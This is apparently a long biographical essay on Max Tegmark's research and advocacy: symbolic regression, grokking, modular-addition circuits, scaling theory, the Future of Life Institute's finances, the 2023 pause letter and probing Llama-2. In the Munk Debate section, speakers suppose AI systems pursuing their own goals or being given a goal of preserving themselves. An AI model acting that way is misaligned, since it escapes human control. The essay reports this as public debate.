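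3. Brute force. It tries all formulas built from a short list of symbols, shortest first, until time runs out. With six variables the right one is too long to reach.
4. A neural network. The program trains a network on the table, so that it can estimate the force at points the table doesn't contain.
5. Symmetry. It adds the same amount to both y coordinates and checks whether the network's output changes. It doesn't, so only their difference matters, and one variable g can replace the two. The z coordinates likewise reduce to one variable, h. Four variables are left.
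6. Separability. A function of two variables is a product of two separate parts if f(x, y) × f(c, d) = f(x, d) × f(c, y) for fixed values c and d. The network supplies all four numbers. Here the test shows that a stands apart from b, g and h, so the program splits the problem in two.
7. A fresh start on each part. The first part is simply a. The second becomes a polynomial when the program turns it upside down: (b − 1)² + g² + h².

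Multiplying everything back together gives (Gm₁²/x₁²) × a / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²], which simplifies to Newton's formula. The program needed about 100 minutes and a million rows of data.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and it found all of them. Eureqa, the best commercial program, found 71. But Udrescu and Tegmark had adjusted their program while working on these equations, which they acknowledged were in effect a training set. A fairer test used 20 more equations from other textbooks, which they chose only after fixing the settings. AI Feynman solved 18 of these and Eureqa solved 3. Of the two that AI Feynman missed, one would have taken another two years of brute-force search and the other about 100 times the age of the universe.

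The program did less well on arbitrary formulas not taken from nature, solving 66.7 per cent of them to Eureqa's 48.9 per cent. The argument about deep and cheap learning would predict this, because without symmetry or separability there is little for the network to discover.

The program did less well when the data contained errors, as real measurements do. In the paper's own tests, it still recovered almost half the equations with 1 per cent noise added, but noise of one part in 10,000 was enough to stop it recovering the gravity formula.

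Independent tests showed the same weakness. In 2021 William La Cava and colleagues published SRBench, a comparison of 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 problems, including the Feynman equations. They tested AI Feynman 2.0, an improved version that Tegmark's group had presented at NeurIPS. On clean data with a known formula, it recovered the exact answer about half the time, far more often than any other method. With 1 per cent noise in the data, several other methods overtook it, including some ordinary genetic algorithms, which improve a population of formulas by mutation and selection. AI Feynman's design makes this likely, because it accepts a symmetry only if the network's outputs match closely, and noise makes the network less accurate, whereas a genetic algorithm needs only one candidate formula to fit better than another.

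The test set is still in use, though the program no longer leads on it. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) treats the Feynman equations as a standard benchmark, but notes that the tables, oddly, let constants of nature such as G vary like any other input, which favours methods built to eliminate variables.

To find formulas that fit data, scientists now often use genetic algorithms that also tune numerical constants, such as Miles Cranmer's open-source PySR. In a 2025 update of the SRBench benchmark, no method did best on every test. More recently, researchers have used language models to propose formulas based on subject knowledge from their training. The Feynman equations are a poor test of this approach because a language model may have memorized them.

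AI Feynman fits the aim in the title of Tegmark's 2018 talk, "Intelligible Intelligence". The program trains a black-box network on the data, then discards the network and keeps a formula that anyone can check. His group later tried to read formulas directly from a new kind of network, the KAN, and to extract whole programs from trained networks. None of these methods works for a chatbot, whose behaviour nobody expects to fit a short formula.

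### Why some networks learn late

From 2022 the group studied how networks change during training, including a discovery by Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI. Power's team trained small networks on tasks such as modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, so with 12 numbers, 8 + 6 = 2. With 59 numbers there are 3,481 possible questions. A network trained on some of them soon answers those perfectly but fails on the rest, so it has evidently memorized the answers. If training continues, sometimes for a hundred times as long, the network may abruptly start answering the unseen questions correctly. The OpenAI group called this grokking.

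In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) proposed an effective theory, the physicists' term for a simplified description that keeps only the quantities that matter, as temperature replaces the motions of individual molecules. Their theory tracks the vectors (lists of numbers) by which the network represents 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a network learning addition has both 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 among its training examples, training pulls the sum of the vectors for 2 and 5 towards the sum for 3 and 4, because the answers are the same. Enough such pairs force the vectors into an evenly spaced row. The sum for 1 and 6 then also lands in the right place, although the network has never seen 1 + 6. With too few pairs the row never forms, which explains why a network needs a minimum amount of data to grok.

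They also borrowed the phase diagram, the kind of chart that shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. They used training settings as the axes and found four phases: comprehension, where the network learns the rule quickly; grokking, where it learns the rule late; memorization, where it never learns the rule; and confusion, where it cannot learn even the training examples. Other researchers adopted the scheme, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) still sorts its training runs into the same four phases.

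In the group's next paper, *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark gave a simpler explanation based on the weight norm, the overall size of a network's parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares). They found that the error on training examples, plotted against the weight norm, looks like an L. It is high for small weights, then stays near zero however large they get. The error on new examples looks like a U, with its lowest point at a middling weight norm. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training examples almost at once, after which training barely changes the weights because the training error is already near zero.

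What moves it is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If the weights start at size w₀, decay at rate γ, and have to reach size w_c before the network generalizes, the wait is

t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ.

Weights that start at twice the right size and shrink by 0.1 per cent a step take about 690 steps to reach the right size. With a tenth of the decay, they take about 6,900.

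Guided by the theory, the three researchers produced grokking on ordinary data by training a network on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of the usual 60,000 and starting it with enlarged weights. They got a weaker version with film reviews, using weights six times the normal size. That network fitted its training reviews within 100 steps but didn't start to improve on new ones until about step 1,000. A network that predicts a property of molecules also learned late when they tripled its starting weights. Holding the weights at a small fixed size almost eliminated grokking on arithmetic. These experiments convincingly show that weight size matters, though they admitted that inflating the weights "seems a bit artificial".

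In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does modular addition and tracked how that mechanism formed during training. The network memorized its examples over the first 1,400 passes through the training data. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built a circuit (a part of the network that does one particular job) that could compute the answers. Accuracy on new questions jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

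Two rival explanations of grokking came out the same autumn. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn but gives more confident answers for the same weight size, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, while a general rule needs the same weights however many examples it covers, so there should be a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient. They predicted two effects that nobody had reported. A network that had already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if trained further on less than the critical amount of data ("ungrokking"), and a network trained on close to that amount might grok only partially. They observed both effects,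 which is stronger support for their explanation than accounting for a known effect would be.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues explained grokking without relying on weight decay. In lazy training, a network's internal features barely change and it only learns how to combine them, while in rich training it develops new features. They argue that a network groks when it begins with lazy training, fits the training data using features poorly suited to the task, and only later learns better ones.

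It is hard to choose between Kumar's theory and Tegmark's because they predict many of the same things. Large starting weights tend to make training lazy, so the experiments in *Omnigrok* fit both theories about equally well. *Position* (2025) lists shrinking the starting weights among several ways to leave the lazy regime and remove the delay in generalization.

Later tests have cast doubt on weight size as a universal cause of grokking. The clearest counterexample is work by Golechha, cited in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). Golechha got networks to grok without weight decay, and while their weights were growing, on digits and film reviews, the kinds of data Tegmark's group had used. On the other hand, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of equal width had nearly the same average weight size when they grokked, within about 15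 per cent. Changing the shape of the neurons' response changed how quickly a network reached that size, but hardly changed the size itself.

The best reading is that grokking in general is a shift from lazy to rich training, and that weight decay is one common cause of that shift. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports this with a mathematical analysis in which a network quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of weight size unclear, and new explanations were still appearing in October 2026. The theory from Tegmark's group turned out to be incomplete, but this is a respectable outcome because many researchers worked to find out what it was missing.

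### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda's group had found that their network adds numbers much as a person adds hours on a clock. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and converts the sum back to a number. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether other networks do the same. They trained one like Nanda's and another without working attention, the part of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that controls how much each input draws on the others. This matters because adding angles requires multiplying coordinates:

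cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Attention can multiply. Without it, a network has to do something else.

In the other procedure, which they named the Pizza, the network still places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 8 + 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, it lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite slices if the circle is a pizza. This requires absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily.

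The Pizza procedure cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, but the answers are 10 and 0. More generally, a network using the Pizza should be less confident the further apart its two numbers are on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this prediction to tell the Pizza from the Clock, in tests with 59 numbers. When they restricted the network without attention to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network resolves the ambiguous cases by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It answered 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

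They then built networks in which they could gradually increase the strength of attention. At a certain strength the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some seemed to use both at once. An appendix reports that only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the share was roughly a tenth. The others solved the problem with lines or stranger curves, which the researchers left for later study.

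This complicated the lesson people had drawn from Nanda's work. Interpretability researchers had hoped that similar networks would learn similar mechanisms, so that understanding one would help them understand the next. But if two slightly different networks can solve a trivial problem in different ways, understanding one language model may not help much with understanding its successor.

Other groups repeated the result and challenged it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports finding the Pizza. At McGill University, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the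 number must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

The same researchers went further that December in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded two of the trained networks that Zhong's group had published. In the first layer after attention, the points formed the same flat disc in the supposed Clock as in the Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each. The researchers concluded that networks could use the Clock method in theory but don't naturally learn it. If so, Nanda's group and Tegmark's both misdescribed the network they called a Clock.

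Zhong's group measured a real difference in the outputs of their two networks, so part of the disagreement is about how different two procedures must be to count as separate. Still, the newer work examined far more networks, and it restores some hope that mechanisms carry over from one network to another. It is a little sobering that experts were still arguing over how tiny networks add two numbers nearly three years after Nanda's paper.

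### The quantization model of scaling

In March 2023, three months before the Clock and Pizza paper, the group had also taken up large language models. Researchers had found that a model's loss, the average error of its predictions, falls smoothly and predictably as they add parameters and data. Particular abilities, though, sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain both at once. They took the name from Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. (It has nothing to do with the quantization that engineers use to shrink models.)

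They supposed that a model's knowledge also comes in chunks, or quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. They assumed that a model either has a given skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the skills' usefulness follows a power law: the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is positive.

The rest is short. Say that each skill, once learned, cuts the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors on the text that needs the others. Its excess loss, the part above the minimum that no model could beat, is therefore proportional to the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k greater than n. For large n an integral is a good approximation to the sum:

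∫ₙ^∞ k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a / a.

So the excess loss falls as n^−a. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the excess loss falls as the same power of model size.

Data works differently, because a skill must appear in the examples at least τ times before the model can learn it. Skill n appears about D × n^−(a+1) times in D examples, ignoring a constant factor. The last skill the model can learn appears τ times, so its n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). Substituting this into n^−a gives an excess loss that falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

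If a = 0.5, a model with four times the capacity learns four times as many skills, and its excess loss halves, because 4^−0.5 = 1/2. Learning that many skills from data takes eight times as many examples (8^(1/1.5) = 4), because the additional skills are rarer. Real language models improve far more slowly. For Pythia, a family of open models, the group measured an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, halving the loss would take over 4,000 times as many parameters.

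They first tested the idea on an artificial task that satisfied its assumptions, made up of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, usually the common ones first, and the average loss across all of them fell smoothly. Even on this task, the theory's predictions were inaccurate. For a = 0.4, the theory predicts that loss falls with training time at an exponent of 0.29, but they measured 0.45, because the networks learned rare puzzles faster than expected.

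The evidence from language models is weaker. The group followed individual predictions across Pythia models of different sizes. A few improved suddenly at one size, but most improved gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggested that the gradual ones depend on many skills, as height depends on many genes. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. They acknowledged that it could be simpler to assume a smooth process with no quanta.

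They also tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 words or word fragments that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters similarly during training. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the result roughly compatible with the theory. But on their artificial task, where they knew the true value was −1.4, the method returned about −1.1, an error so large that the method could hardly have ruled the theory out.

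Few others have tested the model, but one test is encouraging. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applied the model to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions follows a power law, and the program improved on common positions before rare ones, as the model predicts. A smooth decline in loss is weak evidence for the model by itself, since other theories predict it too. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), for instance, derives a power law without assuming that the frequency with which skills are useful follows one.

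Michaud and colleagues hoped that the model would help with interpretability. If a network is a collection of separate skills, understanding it means listing them and perhaps translating each into ordinary code. Two years later, Michaud, Tegmark and Asher Parker-Sartori reported results that made this look harder. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2025, they found that some skills build on others, so a network may need broad training to learn a narrow task. They also found that a skill often isn't confined to a particular set of parts that an engineer could remove.

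## 2021 to 2023: new funding and the call to pause AI training

FLI was a small charity for its first seven years. It spent less than $500,000 in 2020, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it digital coins with a market value of about $665 million.

### Where Buterin's money went

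The coins were Shiba Inu, a joke currency named after a breed of dog. Buterin had apparently received them as a gift only days earlier, according to a Politico report reprinted as *ai apocalypse* (2024). The valuation multiplied the number of coins by the going price, but selling that many coins drives the price down, so FLI could never have collected the full sum.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported a loss of 123.6 million dollars on the assets it sold in 2021. Its *2023 financial statement* shows a further loss of 150.8 million on investments in 2022. That leaves about 390 million, a little under 60 per cent of the widely reported figure.

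| Year | Total spending (million dollars) | Grants to other organizations (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 |

The later rows come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

About half of the 2022 figure went to two organizations related to FLI. FLI gave 162.6 million dollars to set up the Lightcone Foundation and 25 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on tax filings. Lightcone now funds FLI in turn, and in 2025 it gave 45.2 million dollars, nearly all of FLI's income that year. FLI says on its *Finances* page that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, that he attached no conditions, and that he has no say in FLI's decisions.

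FLI also gave some of the money to the Improve the News Foundation, a nonprofit that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had founded in 2020 to sort news reports with machine learning. It gave $3.25 million in 2021 and about $5 million later.

### Fellowships for machine learning researchers

In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants programme funded by the gift, including the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. These support doctoral students and recent graduates working on what FLI calls AI existential safety, meaning research to stop AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A panel of 25 academics chose the first fellows, eight doctoral and one postdoctoral, from almost 100 applicants (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*).

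Doctoral fellows at American, British or Canadian universities got tuition and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year for five years, plus $10,000 a year for expenses such as travel and computing. The postdoctoral stipend was $80,000. Doctoral students often depend on their supervisor's grants and so have to work on their supervisor's topics. Five years of independent funding can let a student work on safety even if nobody else in the department does.

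Few of the 2015 grants had gone to deep learning, but most of these fellows worked in mainstream machine learning. For example, Stephen Casper at MIT worked on interpretable and robust AI, and Alexander Pan at Berkeley worked on anomaly detection. Five of the nine were at Berkeley, which already had a strong safety group under Russell, so some would probably have found the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of some postdoctoral fellows. The 2023 class was smaller, with three doctoral students and one postdoc.

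The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later became uneasy about where its fellows might go next. Fellows must now confirm that they are aware of its view on jobs at companies that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any task, without pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI considers these jobs a net negative for humanity, even on a safety team. Two of the first fellows, Johannes Treutlein and Erik Jones, went on to do safety research at Anthropic.

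FLI also supported established technical groups. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists that year's grants, including $1.86 million for FAR AI, which runs safety research projects, and $1.4 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That team became METR, now one of the best-known independent testers of the leading companies' models. FLI was only one of the team's funders, but this grant probably has the clearest link to what AI companies do today.

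### The Nya Dagbladet controversy

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark had signed a letter of intent, and his brother had written for the paper. FLI never paid the money. Tegmark said FLI had rejected the grant long before any journalist asked about it, because of what its background checks uncovered. FLI stated that it found racism, antisemitism and white supremacy despicable and would never knowingly support a group that promoted them.

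FLI explained why it withdrew, but not why it signed a letter of intent before finishing its checks. The affair embarrassed Tegmark, particularly in Sweden, but there is little sign that he lost scientific allies over it. Two months later, Bengio and Russell were advising FLI on its next open letter.

### What the pause letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on March 14, 2023. FLI's staff wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in response to the race among AI companies, and dated it March 22. The 2015 letter had asked only for more research. This one made a specific demand:

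- All AI labs should immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4".
- They should stop for at least six months.
- The pause should be public and verifiable, and include all key actors.
- If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance. Any system that followed the rules was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with governments on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Other AI research and the use of existing models could continue.

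The threshold was vague. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) first described the limit as applying to models "larger than GPT-4" and then suggested measuring the total computation used in training. Size and training computation are different measures, since a small model trained for longer can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had also kept both figures secret for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have put a number on either limit.

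### Who signed

Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added false names, including that of Yann LeCun, who said he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. FLI tightened its checks and said the signatures at the top of the list were genuine, but the earliest totals may be unreliable.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on March 29. Two days later FLI claimed that they included over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, although the chief executives could include heads of very small companies. The total number of signatories reached 27,565 by May 5 and eventually passed 33,000.

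Yoshua Bengio was the most important signer because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for deep learning. Other signers included Russell, Bart Selman, the neural network pioneer John Hopfield, and Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. The published list also included three DeepMind researchers, one of them FLI's co-founder Krakovna, although the demand was aimed at companies like DeepMind.

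The heads of the leading labs did not sign the letter, nor did Andrew Ng, LeCun or Geoffrey Hinton. When Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about AI's dangers, he called a pause "utterly unrealistic".

Not all the signers wanted the pause the letter demanded. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed but said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT interviewed early signatories for their 2023 study *Why They're Worried*. Few of these experts expected the pause to happen, and many were more worried about misinformation, careless deployment or the speed of development than about human extinction. They signed to raise an alarm. The interviews covered only a small group of early signers, so they cannot show what the other 33,000 thought, but they are a good reason not to assume that every signer shared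 Tegmark's view of the risk.

### What happened afterwards

No lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as its existing plan. By May, Google was training a rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter but predicted that the leading developers would ignore it, founded his own AI company that same March and announced it in July.

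In its annual report for 2023, FLI credited the letter with starting a global conversation that reached boardrooms and legislatures. It saw the letter's urgency reflected in stricter European rules, hearings in the US Congress, and the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November. At the summit, 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Tegmark was one of about a hundred people invited. He told *The Guardian* that the letter had made it acceptable to voice fears that people had kept to themselves.

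Some of the influence credited to FLI is well supported. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on technology law responded to the letter. They called parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and asked world leaders to hold a summit on AI. FLI also recommended that governments meet again every six months after Bletchley, and governments scheduled further summits in South Korea and France. The rest is harder to attribute to FLI, because the European Union had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021 and ChatGPT had given politicians a reason to ask about AI.

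### The objections and FLI's replies

Ng called the six-month moratorium a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them halt a technology they did not understand would set a bad precedent. FLI replied that very few companies could train such models, and that the biggest training runs need so much computing power that regulators could track them. This was reasonable as a long-term plan. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump later revoked. But regulators had no such system in March 2023, and FLI admitted that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months, so the pause was realistic only if the companies agreed to it voluntarily.

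Other critics feared that a pause would let foreign rivals catch up. FLI answered that six months was too short for that and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. It pointed to biologists' temporary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. The comparison is weak because those biologists worked mostly in publicly funded laboratories and were not racing to release a product.

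The angriest response came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), about the costs of ever-larger language models, such as energy use and biased output. The paper compares these models to parrots because they stitch together plausible text without understanding it. FLI listed it first among its sources for the statement that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

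The four answered that the letter's sensible proposals, such as watermarks, were lost among "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds made the companies' products sound more impressive than they were and drew attention away from people AI was already harming, such as badly paid data workers and artists whose work the companies had taken without permission. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose what their models were trained on and take responsibility for the results.

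FLI said that it cared about present harms too, had supported laws against them, and saw no need to choose. This is partly fair, since several of its proposals would have helped with both. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported the sentence that cited it, not the whole letter. This was a poor defence, because they objected to that sentence.

LeCun and Ng thought the danger was unproven. In an online discussion that April, they argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public and leave research alone. LeCun said that nobody yet had a design for human-level AI, so it was too early to work out how to make one safe, just as nobody could have designed seat belts before there were cars. FLI conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive, but argued that the stakes justified caution. Neither side had a test that could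 settle the disagreement in 2023. But LeCun's point counts against the six-month deadline, because it would be hard to write safety rules for an unknown design in that time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little, and wrote in *Time* that he had not signed it because it understated the danger. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke it, though he considered a six-month pause better than nothing. If he was right that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, six months would hardly have helped. But most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would not have signed a proposal like his.

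### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, Tegmark and Bengio debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, before a large audience in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

Tegmark argued that people control other species because people are smarter, and could lose control to machines that are smarter still. Someone might use such machines to do harm, or the machines might pursue goals of their own. He pressed his opponents to explain how they would prevent this, since something can be a threat without being certain to happen. Bengio added that machines can copy themselves and share what they learn far faster than people can, and that just one reckless person could give a powerful system the goal of preserving itself.

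LeCun replied that engineers would build future systems around objectives and limits that people choose, and improve them step by step, the way they had made jet engines extremely reliable. Mitchell called the disaster stories speculation. She found it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity and still misunderstand what people had asked it to do, and she warned that these fears distracted from real problems.

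Mitchell's argument is effective against stories in which an AI destroys the world by taking an order too literally. It is weaker against the case in Tegmark's 2014 essay, in which the machine understands what people want but does something else. LeCun's analogy is also weak, because engineers made jet engines safe by studying failures, and the motion concerned a failure that might leave nobody alive to study it.

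Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 per cent disagreed. Afterwards, 64 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. LeCun and Mitchell won under the event's rules because they had changed more minds, although nearly two thirds of the audience still sided with Tegmark and Bengio. The audience were paying members of the public, not a sample of researchers, so the vote mainly shows that Tegmark did not persuade doubters that night.

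### Whether the letter helped or hurt him among researchers

The letter ended Tegmark's position as a neutral host. LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis and Sutskever had all signed the Asilomar principles, but only Bengio signed the letter. This was partly because the letter asked for a pause. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask anyone to stop work. Hinton, Hassabis, Altman, Sutskever and Bengio all signed it. Many leading researchers evidently shared Tegmark's worry but rejected the pause he called for.

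His relations with researchers who study AI's present harms also got worse, and they had little reason to trust him after the dispute over the citation.

Tegmark gained a powerful ally in Bengio, who defended the pause in public, shared a stage with him in Toronto, and soon redirected much of his own research to safety. Bengio has attributed his change of mind mainly to ChatGPT, so Tegmark deserves little credit for it, but FLI gave Bengio a campaign to join. Hinton and Bengio both signed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence.

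On balance, the letter raised Tegmark's standing among researchers who were already worried about AI risk and lowered it among those who were not. It had no visible effect on his scientific reputation. Later that year NeurIPS accepted his group's papers "The Clock and the Pizza" and "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling", though its reviewers do not see authors' names.

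## 2023 to 2024: what language models represent about space, time and truth

On May 6 and 7, 2023, six weeks after FLI published its pause letter, researchers met at MIT for a conference on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's parameters and activations.

The field was tiny. MIT's *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration* offered help with travel and hotels, mentioned a possible dinner cruise in Boston Harbor for everyone attending, and welcomed people from companies as well as universities. One speaker, Omohundro (2023), argued for mathematical proof in his talk, *Provably Safe AGI*, because he thought existing ways of aligning AI were too "soft" to guarantee anything. That summer MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, had 60 fellows, and about a fifth of its projects were on mechanistic interpretability.

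Researchers were asking these questions before the field had its name. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop, where language researchers discuss what goes on inside neural networks, to November 2018. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019. Researchers from that period had already learned to be suspicious of probes.

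Tegmark was more successful at bringing researchers together on interpretability than he had been with the pause letter. In July 2024 he helped organize ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* with Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and three others. He also gave the welcome remarks at NEMI (2024), a New England workshop. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists him alongside researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, who did not have to agree with him about a pause to work on the paper.

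*Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto Tegmark wrote with Omohundro, relies on research into what models represent, together with formal verification, to make powerful AI provably safe. People would extract what a neural network had learned and restate it in a formal language that a computer can reason about. To do that, they would first have to find out what the numbers inside the network represent.

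### A map inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from language models. They mainly used Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. They gave the model only a place name, such as "Caspian Sea", and recorded one layer's activations at the end of the name (8,192 numbers in the largest model). They then fitted a probe that used one weighted sum of these numbers to predict latitude and another to predict longitude, and tested it on names they had not used to fit it.

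If A is the table of activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates, the weights W minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its examples. For people and events, a single set of weights predicts a date.

The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

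| What the probe predicts | Names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures' year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

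The estimates were worst for New York, probably because most of its entries are obscure schools, churches and bus stops. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network barely helped (0.926 for the world instead of 0.911), so the model holds the information in a simple form. Prompting the model for a place's latitude and longitude also made little difference. Putting ten random word fragments before the name made the estimates noticeably worse.

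Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that their probe could produce what looked like a map even if the model recorded only which country a place is in. The probe could learn to assign a latitude of about 46 degrees north to "in France" and about zero to "in Kenya", and add up these values. In that case, the geography would have come from the probe rather than the model.

To test this, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training examples and then asked the probe to locate places in that country. They measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. For the largest model, the error was 7 per cent with the country included and 16 per cent without it. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. The results were much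 worse for New York, where leaving out a borough raised the error from 26 to 43 per cent, while leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the error. The two called this weak evidence that the model has real coordinates, because the results could also mean that it records larger regions that cross national borders.

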